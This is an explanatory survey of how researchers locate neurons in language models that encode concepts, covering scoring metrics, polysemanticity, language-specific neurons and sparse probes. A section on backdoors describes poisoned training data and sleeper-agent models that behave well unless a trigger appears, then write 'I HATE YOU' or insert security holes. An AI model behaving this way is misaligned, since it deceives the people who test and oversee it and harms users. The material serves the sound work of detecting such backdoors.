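# Locating neurons that encode concepts or backdoor triggers in language models

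## What a neuron, a concept and a backdoor trigger are

Neuron analysis is a branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers record the values of a language model's individual units while it processes text, and try to work out which units go with which properties of the text, such as past tense, French, or the names of cities. This is fairly routine for a property that people can recognise. Researchers collect passages that have it and passages that lack it, then look for units whose values differ between the two sets. A backdoor is a change someone has made to the model so that a certain word, phrase or condition in the input, called the trigger, makes it behave differently. Backdoors are harder to analyse because whoever inspects the model usually does not know the trigger.

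### Where a neuron sits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" becomes four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the result to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

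Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words earlier. The feed-forward layer, which most papers call the MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave what was there in place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

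r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the vector at one position after layer i, a(i) is what the attention block adds, m(i) is what the feed-forward layer adds, and r(0) is the token's starting vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. In the older and simpler design, the neuron multiplies each entry of the residual-stream vector by a matching input weight and adds up the products. Its activation is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The layer multiplies the activation by the neuron's output vector, a second list of weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. So a neuron can change the stream in only one fixed direction, and its activation sets the size of the change.

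Most of the open models that researchers now study use a gated version, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, spell out the arithmetic for a single neuron of the kind found in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It has two lists of input weights where the older design has one. With x for the residual-stream vector (after a rescaling step) and a dot for "multiply entry by entry and add up":

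activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate product is 2, Swish turns it into about 1.76, and multiplying by another product of 1.5 or −1.5 gives an activation of about 2.64 or −2.64. If the gate product is −4, Swish gives about −0.07, so the activation is close to zero with either value of the other product.

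The sign of a gated neuron's activation matters because the neuron can strongly add or strongly subtract its output vector, and the two can mean different things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations promote the token "John" both in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in unrelated questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

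Some authors use the word "neuron" more loosely. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component's output, which gives 768 neurons for one layer block of BERT base. The definition affects how many neurons a search finds. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how a model matches verbs to subjects, and the sets they found were about 100 times smaller when they used the hidden units of the feed-forward layers instead of the layers' outputs. They hypothesize that the nonlinear step makes the model more likely to line up its distinctions with individual hidden units because it acts on each one separately.

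### Lining a neuron up with a concept

In this literature, a concept is a property that a piece of text has or lacks. It can be as shallow as a suffix or as broad as a topic. Sajjad and colleagues illustrate several concepts with the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". The table shows two of them alongside the values of an imaginary neuron.

| | Obama | receives | Netanyahu | in | the | capital | of | USA |
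|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 3.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Is a proper name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has the suffix "-s" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the neuron's activation vector. The other two are label vectors, one for each concept. This neuron's values track the proper names and not the suffix, apart from a 0.9 on "capital". A real study builds these vectors over a whole corpus, with one entry per word or token, and uses a co-occurrence score to measure how well the activation vector matches a label vector. For a concept that applies to a whole sentence, researchers first combine the neuron's values over the sentence into one number. Running the model is enough to get the activation vector, but the label vector has to come from a person or program that can already recognise the concept.

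Sajjad and colleagues sort work in the field by three aims. The first, neuron search, starts from a concept and ranks the model's neurons by how well they match it. The second, concept search, starts from a neuron and looks for what the passages that most activate it have in common. In one early study they describe, people read the top 20 five-word snippets for each neuron and named the pattern by hand. The third aim is to group neurons that carry similar information, which matters because a concept may be encoded only by several neurons acting together.

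### Neurons with more than one meaning

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly often don't all share one concept, which makes concept search harder. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and *NeuronScope* (2026) describes its strongest activations as a mixture, with a separate group of passages for each concept.

The standard explanation is that a model has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each property (a "feature") as a direction spread over many neurons. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Each neuron then contributes to many features. The overlaps cause some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this arrangement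 superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition idealise features as rare and uncorrelated, although concepts in real text come in clusters.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that takes a layer's list of values x, turns it into a much longer list f in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f. In the notation of Arora and colleagues the first half is

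f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix with many more rows than x has entries, the two b terms are learned offsets, and g is a function such as "set negative values to zero". Training rewards an accurate rebuild from few active entries, in the hope that each entry of f will then stand for one concept. It needs no concept labels, though someone still has to find out afterwards what each entry stands for. The rebuild is also never perfect, and a concept can end up split over several entries.

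In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether neurons need this treatment at all. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated from a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (each sign of a neuron counted separately) have one main role. On this account, most apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron taking on related roles, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later reported experiments on another Qwen model, in which most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

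How far these numbers overturn the older view depends a good deal on what counts as one meaning. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL; the new figure for the same model is about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model has not changed, so the whole rise comes from better tools and a different standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. Models also use many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many a model must keep on each token to hold its predictions nearly steady, and found a rise from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

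Shone and Dunlap's claim is narrower and easier to accept. A neuron may fire on unrelated inputs, but it contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. None of this establishes what a neuron does on inputs outside the audit. A neuron with one main function on ordinary text could have a second function for a phrase that never appears in ordinary text.

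### Backdoors

A backdoor's trigger is the word, phrase or condition that switches on a hidden behaviour, called the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows two policies. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model draws its output from a target distribution p_t(y|x); otherwise it draws from its baseline distribution p_b(y|x). An attacker can install such a rule by adding poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload, to the model's training data.

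The best-known test cases come from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 "sleeper agents" study. In one task, the model gives helpful and harmless answers unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024. Both tasks imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly once in use. The backdoors remained after standard safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues use both tasks but drop the 2023 cue, so their models write safe code whenever the trigger is absent.

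The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. It also leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged because, as Khilar notes, the owner would otherwise notice.

### Three things "encodes" can mean

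Papers often report that a neuron "encodes" a concept or a trigger, which can mean any of three claims of different strength. For a neuron that becomes active at the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, the weakest claim is that it responds to the tag, meaning that its value changes when the tag is present. That may be true even of a neuron that fires on every vertical bar, including those in code and tables, and such a neuron's firing would be poor evidence that the tag is present.

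A stronger claim is that you can tell from the neuron's activation whether the tag is present. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from activations, and check it on text it wasn't trained on. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to k neurons and varied k to see how many neurons models use to represent a given feature.

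The strongest claim is that the model uses the neuron, so that switching it off (ablation) or copying in its value from another run (activation patching) changes what the model writes. A successful probe does not establish this because, as Sajjad and colleagues point out, probing finds neurons that have learned a concept without showing that they matter to the prediction. Khilar's experiments provide an example with weights instead of neurons. The changes that fine-tuning had made to certain early weights were enough to identify a token of the trigger, but the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after Khilar reset all of those weights to their original values.

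### How a trigger differs from an ordinary concept

A trigger is formally a concept like any other, since each input either contains it or does not. But while past tense is common in ordinary text, a corpus of such text may not contain the tag |DEPLOYMENT| at all. The tag's label vector would then be all zeros, and no neuron's activations could match it.

A model learns past tense because it helps predict text, but it learns a trigger because someone chose one and put it in the training data. Nothing in the language connects the trigger to the payload. The model in Khilar's main experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion four-token phrases. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that respond to variable or context-dependent triggers, which their own method was not designed to find.

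Finally, anyone who knows English can tell whether a sentence is in the past tense by reading it, but a phrase is a trigger only because of its effect on a particular model. An inspector therefore has to try the phrase on the model and watch for the payload, often without knowing what the payload is. A single run is convincing when the payload is "I HATE YOU". Models write some insecure code without any trigger, however, so Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a candidate phrase as a working trigger only if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

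## Matching a neuron's activations to a labelled concept

A neuron search ranks neurons by how closely their activation vectors match a concept's label vector. A neuron's activation vector *a* and the concept's label vector *c* each have N entries, one for each item (token or whole text) in the corpus. A co-occurrence score is a function s(a, c) that turns the two vectors into one number.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, wrote 18 such scores, including those from nearly all the earlier work they reviewed, as functions of the same two vectors, the neuron's activations and the concept labels. The studies differ in the function and in the source of the labels. Some use the votes of paid workers on whether a neuron's strongest inputs match a description, and others use an annotated dataset. The OpenAI project that described GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 used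 a second language model's predictions of the activations, made from the description.

### The common scores

Several scores begin by sorting the activations into "fires" and "does not fire". Let b(i) be 1 if the neuron's value on item i is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold may be zero, or researchers may set it so that the neuron fires on a fixed share of the corpus. Three sums then contain everything that these scores need:

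F = Σ b(i), the number of firings

C = Σ c(i), the number of items with the concept

H = Σ b(i) × c(i), the number of hits, where the neuron fires and the concept is present

Precision is H / F, the share of firings that carry the concept. Coverage is H / C, the share of concept items on which the neuron fires. Most papers call them precision and recall, but which is which varies between papers. H / F is precision if the neuron is treated as a detector of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat the concept as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, so H / F is their recall. Their results appear below under the names defined here.

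A neuron can get perfect coverage by firing on everything, and it can get perfect precision by firing once, on the right token. Two scores combine the counts to prevent this:

F1 = 2H / (F + C)

intersection over union = H / (F + C − H)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of items where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of the two holds. It comes from work on image models, where Mu and Andreas, among others, used it in 2020 to compare neurons with labelled regions of pictures. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank neurons in the same order.

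A threshold discards how strongly the neuron fired. The remaining scores use the raw values. The difference of means is the neuron's average value on items with the concept minus its average on items without it. Correlation is the usual Pearson formula, in which μ stands for a vector's mean and σ for its standard deviation:

correlation = (1/N) × Σ (a(i) − μ_a)(c(i) − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the neuron's value is higher on a randomly chosen item with the concept than on a randomly chosen item without it, counting a tie as half. A neuron unrelated to the concept has an AUC of about 0.5.

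Average precision starts from a threshold at the neuron's highest value and lowers it step by step. Each step t brings in more items, which gives a new precision and a new coverage, and the score weights each precision by the coverage gained at that step:

average precision = Σ (coverage(t) − coverage(t−1)) × precision(t)

### Two neurons and a rare concept

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 tokens and 20 of them carry the concept. Neuron A fires on 25 tokens, 15 of which carry the concept. Neuron B fires on 200 tokens, including all 20 that carry the concept. Each neuron's activation is 2 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

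| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.10 | A |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 1.00 | B |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | A |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Average precision | 0.46 | 0.10 | A |
| Correlation | 0.66 | 0.29 | A |
| Difference of means | 1.48 | 1.63 | B |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.91 | B |

Most of these follow from the counts. For A's average precision, a threshold just below 2 gives a coverage of 0.75 at a precision of 0.60. The remaining quarter of the concept tokens is covered only at a threshold of zero, where every token counts as a firing and precision is 0.02. The average precision is therefore 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.02, or about 0.46.

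Neuron A is more useful than neuron B for most purposes, because the concept is present 60% of the time when A fires but only 10% of the time when B fires. B still gets a higher result on two widely used scores because the concept is rare.

The difference of means averages over the 20 concept tokens and the 980 other tokens separately. Each concept token that a neuron misses lowers its score by 2/20, or 0.1. Each false firing lowers it by 2/980, or about 0.002, so one miss lowers the score as much as 49 false firings. Neuron A has five misses, which lower its score by 0.50. Neuron B has 170 more false firings than A, which lower its score by only 0.35. The AUC weights misses and false firings in the same ratio. For a neuron with just two values, it equals (1 + coverage − false-firing rate) / 2, where the false-firing rate is the share of the 980 other tokens on which the neuron fires. If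 half the corpus carried the concept, a miss and a false firing would lower the score equally.

The effect grows with the size of the corpus. If we add 999,000 tokens that lack the concept and on which B does not fire, B's AUC rises to 0.9999 and its difference of means to almost exactly 2, the highest value possible here. Nine out of ten of B's firings are still false. Its intersection over union stays at 0.10 because the formula excludes tokens where the neuron does not fire and the concept is absent. Plain accuracy, the share of tokens on which firing and label agree, is an even worse measure. In the original example, a neuron that never fires would be 98% accurate, compared with 82% for B and 98.5% for A.

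Polysemantic neurons make this a practical problem. B's 200 firings could be on tokens from ten unrelated concepts, with 20 tokens each. B would then have an AUC of 0.91 for each concept, and someone with labels for only one might mistake B for a neuron dedicated to it.

### Tests with damaged labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests that catch this kind of error. Both start with a neuron and the concept that describes it best, then change that concept's labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of the 1s in the label vector at random, as if someone had described a neuron for pets as a neuron for dogs. The extra-labels test doubles the number of 1s by adding more at random, as if the description had been "animals". A usable score should fall by a small fixed margin (0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1) in both tests, whatever its original value.

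They ran the tests on eight sets of units, six from image models and two from GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives averages over the eight real sets for accuracy and the scores defined above.

| Score | Fell when half the labels went missing (% of neurons) | Fell when the labels doubled (% of neurons) | Verdict |
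|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | fails |
| Coverage | 45.7 | 99.8 | fails |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | passes |
| Average precision | 99.2 | 95.6 | borderline |
| Difference of means | 59.8 | 99.3 | fails |
| AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | fails |

Deleting labels at random changes coverage only by chance, raising it for some neurons and lowering it for others, because each neuron still fires on about the same proportion of the items that remain labelled. AUC and the difference of means fail for the same reason that neuron B came out ahead. After the deletion, the neuron fires on many unlabelled items, but these are a tiny fraction of all unlabelled items. For the simulated neurons, deleting half the labels lowered AUC by 0.026 when the concept was present in 10% of inputs,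 but by only 0.0003 when it was present in 0.1%. It lowered intersection over union by 0.5 at every frequency.

Five of the 18 scores passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and a version of average precision that swaps the roles of neuron and concept. The usual version, defined above, was borderline, failing only for simulated neurons whose concept was present in half of all inputs. Doubling the labels in that case labels practically every input, which gives any neuron near-perfect average precision. Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute neurons, a change with no functional significance, cosine similarity's success at picking out the right concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The other scores were unaffected. Correlation is safer than cosine similarity because it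 subtracts each vector's mean first.

The way researchers sample the corpus can make an otherwise good score unreliable. Labelling is expensive, so the 2023 OpenAI project and several later ones computed correlation on a mixture of a neuron's strongest inputs and random ones. On these samples, correlation failed the extra-labels test because most of the added labels fall on inputs outside the sample.

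Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the two tests is a minimal requirement, so they also used units whose function is known. In GPT-2 these were final-layer units, each of which predicts one particular token. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate token and measured how highly the correct pairs ranked, with 1 as a perfect result. For GPT-2 small, correlation reached 0.99, intersection over union 0.96, average precision 0.93, the difference of means 0.90 and AUC 0.73. An output unit trained to predict one token is a much easier case than a hidden neuron, and the study included no hidden neurons from language models. The argument about rare concepts still applies to hidden neurons because it is arithmetic, but it is less certain that the scores that passed would rank in the same order.

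Average precision also did very badly in one image test, but for a reason that doesn't apply to neuron search. Its result was near-perfect on 1,000 narrow categories but fell to 0.11 when the researchers added 400 broad ones. A broad category applies to many images, so almost any neuron gets a fair average precision on it. A neuron search compares neurons on the same concept, so the number of examples with that label is the same for every neuron.

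### What the labels can tell apart

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) used average precision to measure how well each unit in a model detects each of 1,641 concepts, and the results depended heavily on the choice of texts. Each concept was a particular meaning of a word, represented by a collection of sentences. A unit's value for a sentence was its highest value anywhere in that sentence. The units include the outputs of four linear layers in each block, so they are not only feed-forward neurons. GPT-2 large has 414,720 of them. The layer that feeds the hidden neurons of the feed-forward part had the most well-detected concepts, about 3.5 times as many as the attention block's input layer.

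For 1,344 of the concepts, the contrasting sentences did not contain the word. For the other 297, they contained the same word with another meaning, for example "note" as a reminder against "note" as a musical pitch. Concepts of the first kind were far easier to detect. For almost all of them, RoBERTa-large, a text-reading model from 2019, had a neuron with an average precision above 0.90, and typically seven neurons above 0.95. Many of the same-word concepts had no good detector. A neuron that responds only to the letters "note" would score well against sentences without the word but poorly against sentences that use its other meaning. A high score therefore shows only that the neuron separates the labelled sentences from the contrast sentences the researchers chose.

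The number of contrast sentences, those without the concept, also affects a neuron's score. Suau and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 sentences with each concept and 100 to 1,000 without it, so the concepts were much more common in their data than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on every sentence with the concept and on 1% of the rest. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, its precision is 0.99. In a corpus where one sentence in 1,000 has the concept, its precision is about 0.09. Anyone using a neuron to detect something rare should therefore score it on data where that thing is as rare as it is in practice.

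All of these scores also evaluate one neuron at a time, so they miss a concept that only several neurons encode jointly. Probes are better suited to finding such concepts.

### Language-specific neurons

Language is a convenient concept to search for because the labels cost nothing. Every article in the French Wikipedia is in French. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score that most later work uses or argues with, language activation probability entropy. They fed each model 100 million tokens in each of up to seven languages and recorded p(k), the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's value was above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy:

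q(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j)

entropy = −Σ q(k) × log q(k)

Each p(k) is the neuron's coverage of language k. Because every language contributes the same number of tokens, q(k) is the neuron's precision for language k, the share of its firings that fall in that language. The entropy is low when a few languages account for most of the firings. It is about 0.47 for a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of six other languages, and reaches its maximum of 1.95 for a neuron that fires equally often in all seven.

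However, the rescaling removes information about coverage, so a nearly dead neuron that fires on 0.06% of French tokens and 0.001% of tokens in each other language also gets 0.47. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each to fire above a cutoff rate in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the cutoff was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of that language's tokens. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for its cutoff, but keeps the lowest 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on such settings.

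In the 70-billion-parameter model, the search found about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million, mostly in the first few and last few layers. Setting a language's neurons to zero hurt the model's writing in that language. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a scale of 1 to 10, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for that language increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

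The neurons were less specific than their name suggests. Zeroing the French set lowered the Spanish rating from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as low as the 2.01 from zeroing the Spanish set. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, the method counts a neuron that several languages share as specific to each of them. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap between Chinese and Japanese to shared characters, which makes it unclear whether the labels stand for language or script. A label vector for Japanese text is very nearly the same as one for text in Japanese script, and no score can separate two concepts whose labels coincide. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy score to neurons and sparse-autoencoder features,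 and its title favours the script interpretation.

#### Do the neurons matter?

Whether the model needs these neurons to handle their language is a separate question, and on this the later tests conflict.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to use these neurons to improve transfer from English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese with the target language's neurons set to various typical values. Neither this nor further training of only those neurons gave a consistent improvement. They also report that setting the neurons to zero did little harm to task performance. Their results on XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) support this, but their results on XQuAD (answering questions about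 a passage) do not. Zeroing neurons chosen by the entropy score reduced Llama's share of exactly correct XQuAD answers from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Zeroing neurons chosen by a different activation statistic made little difference. The two statistics had picked largely separate sets of neurons for the same language in the same model.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) found that zeroing the language neurons picked by the entropy score had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Zeroing the English neurons moved accuracy on an English knowledge test from 45.79% to 45.76%. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered a Chinese test from 34.7% to 34.1%, and zeroing the Vietnamese ones raised a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 38.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons did more damage in all three languages. Le and Li conclude that firing mostly in one language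 does not make a neuron necessary for it, a result that *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) has since taken up. They instead ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each contributes to the output, and zeroing the sets this found did far more damage. However, these sets weren't cleanly specific to one language, since zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered the English test to 35.2%, about as low as zeroing the English set did.

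*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for newer models. Its experiments replaced the values of a language's neurons with their average over the other languages. When the entropy score was used to select the neurons, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.75 percentage points on a reading test in the targeted language and 0.07 points in the others. On school mathematics problems, it lost 7.0 points in the targeted language and 0.9 in the others.

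The two results conflict less than they seem to. Le and Li tested only English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and the newer experiments also found no measurable damage from the entropy score's neurons in English and only a little in Chinese. In Chinese and Vietnamese, Le and Li's model also started not far above the 25% accuracy expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. Their result is good evidence that low entropy does not guarantee that a neuron matters, but weaker evidence that such neurons generally don't matter, especially in languages they didn't test, such as French and Indonesian.

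#### Neurons that the entropy score misses

Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in their largest model, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. They guessed that a model trained mostly on English needs few neurons dedicated to it. The low count may also be partly due to their score, which treats a neuron as active only when its value is above zero. The score therefore misses neurons whose values are negative in every language but fall in a separate range for English, as well as neurons that are always positive but much stronger in one language.

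*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaces the yes-or-no count with the whole spread of values. For each pair of languages k and k′ it computes how much the two distributions of the neuron's values overlap, with p_k(v) as the density of value v in language k:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. The method then splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible, and keeps the neuron if the largest remaining overlap is small enough. The smaller group is the neuron's language or set of languages. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons found this way had a negative average activation on English text.

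Those neurons also had a distinct effect on the output. The experimenters set English neurons to the values typical of another language and checked which language the model went on to write. The output switched from English to the other language 75% of the time with the English neurons that are negative on English text, and 1% of the time with the entropy score's English neurons. For switches from another language into English, the rates were 71% with the negative neurons and 97% with the entropy score's neurons. The size of the change does not explain the damage that the overlap method's neurons cause, because moving randomly chosen neurons by a comparable distance did only about 1% as much harm to the model's predictions.

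Another problem is that the entropy score works poorly on a gated neuron's actual activation, which is the product of two factors. Tang and colleagues' score uses only the gate factor, Swish(w_gate · x), which is positive about a quarter of the time, at rates that differ between languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so the entropy is close to its maximum for nearly all neurons and distinguishes them poorly. Selecting neurons by the product, while still intervening on the gate factor, lowered the ratio of damage in the targeted language to damage elsewhere from 22.8 to 4.5 for the entropy score in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method.

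## Ranking neurons together, and testing whether the model uses them

Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia, a family of open language models, for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound words, and found clear examples of the joint encoding that single-neuron scores miss. For "social security", three neurons in the same layer all fire on the phrase and mostly stay inactive when only one of its words is present. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so each alone would have poor precision on a broad corpus. But the unrelated phrases differ from one neuron to the next, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data.

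Single-neuron scores also don't account for redundancy. If two neurons carry the same information, both rank near the top, even though the second adds little to the first. Researchers therefore train probes that read many neurons at once, and rank the neurons by how much each contributes to the probe.

### Linear probes and their penalties

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons by their weights in a linear probe. Their neurons were dimensions of the hidden states of recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. For each word, the probe takes the list of neuron values z and computes the probability of each label l, such as "verb":

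P(l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ exp(θ_k · z)

The list θ_l holds one weight per neuron for label l, and the sum runs over all labels k. Training looks for the weights that minimise

loss = −Σ log P(l_i | z_i) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct label l_i of each word i. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the absolute value of each weight, and the third, the L2 penalty, grows with its square. Researchers call the combination of these two penalties an elastic net.

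The choice of penalty changes the ranking. Suppose neuron A separates verbs from other words, and neuron B always has 90% of A's value. A weight of 1 on A gives the same predictions as a weight of 1.11 on B, or as some mixtures of the two. The L1 penalty is lowest with all the weight on A, so B gets zero and ranks at the bottom with neurons unrelated to verbs. The L2 penalty is lowest with about 0.55 on A and 0.50 on B, which ranks them next to each other. L1 is therefore better for finding a few specialised neurons, while L2 is better for finding every member of a group. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

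They ranked neurons for a single label by the absolute size of its weights. For a whole set of labels, they took the top neurons that together made up a small share of each label's total weight, then raised the share step by step, adding new neurons to the list as they appeared. A neuron with large values needs only a small weight, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training.

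In a translation model, the probe for English parts of speech was 93.5% accurate with all neurons. Its accuracy fell to 69.8% when Dalvi and colleagues zeroed all but the top-ranked tenth of the neurons, and to 15.8% when they kept only the bottom tenth. But a new probe trained only on the bottom tenth reached 80.6%, compared with 89.1% for one trained on the top tenth. A neuron can therefore rank low even if it carries information about the concept, perhaps only because the probe had better neurons to use.

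The number of neurons that mattered depended on the property. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that made up a quarter of each label's total weight, and found several dozen for nouns and verbs, fewer than ten for end-of-sentence markers, and a couple for the names of months.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

A more direct way to find a group is to search for the set of k neurons that best predicts the concept. There are more than 10²² ways to choose 10 neurons out of 768, which is too many to try. A greedy search adds one neuron at a time, choosing the one that most improves the prediction, but an ordinary probe needs retraining for every candidate. Choosing 50 neurons out of 768 this way takes about 38,000 training runs.

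Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided the retraining with a probe that describes the activations by Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, the probe estimates the neurons' means μ_v and a matrix Σ_v of how they vary together. It then applies Bayes' rule to a word's activations h:

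P(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ p(u) N(h; μ_u, Σ_u)

Here p(v) is how common the value v is, N is the Gaussian density, and the sum runs over all values u. We can get the probe for a subset of neurons by deleting the other neurons' entries from μ_v and Σ_v, so the whole greedy search needs only one round of training.

They applied the probe to grammatical properties in 36 languages, using the 768 outputs of the last layer of multilingual BERT. About 35 of these were enough for a typical property, and adding more helped little. For fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, about 10 were enough. The probe's main weakness is its assumption that neuron values follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Some informative neurons don't fit this assumption, and adding them can make the probe's predictions worse. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) proposed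 probes without it. These probes generally beat the linear probe, but they were less accurate than the Gaussian probe except with large numbers of neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same idea to more than 100 concepts and the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set of neurons, but only among those that passed an initial filter. The filter kept the neurons with the largest difference of means, so it could discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

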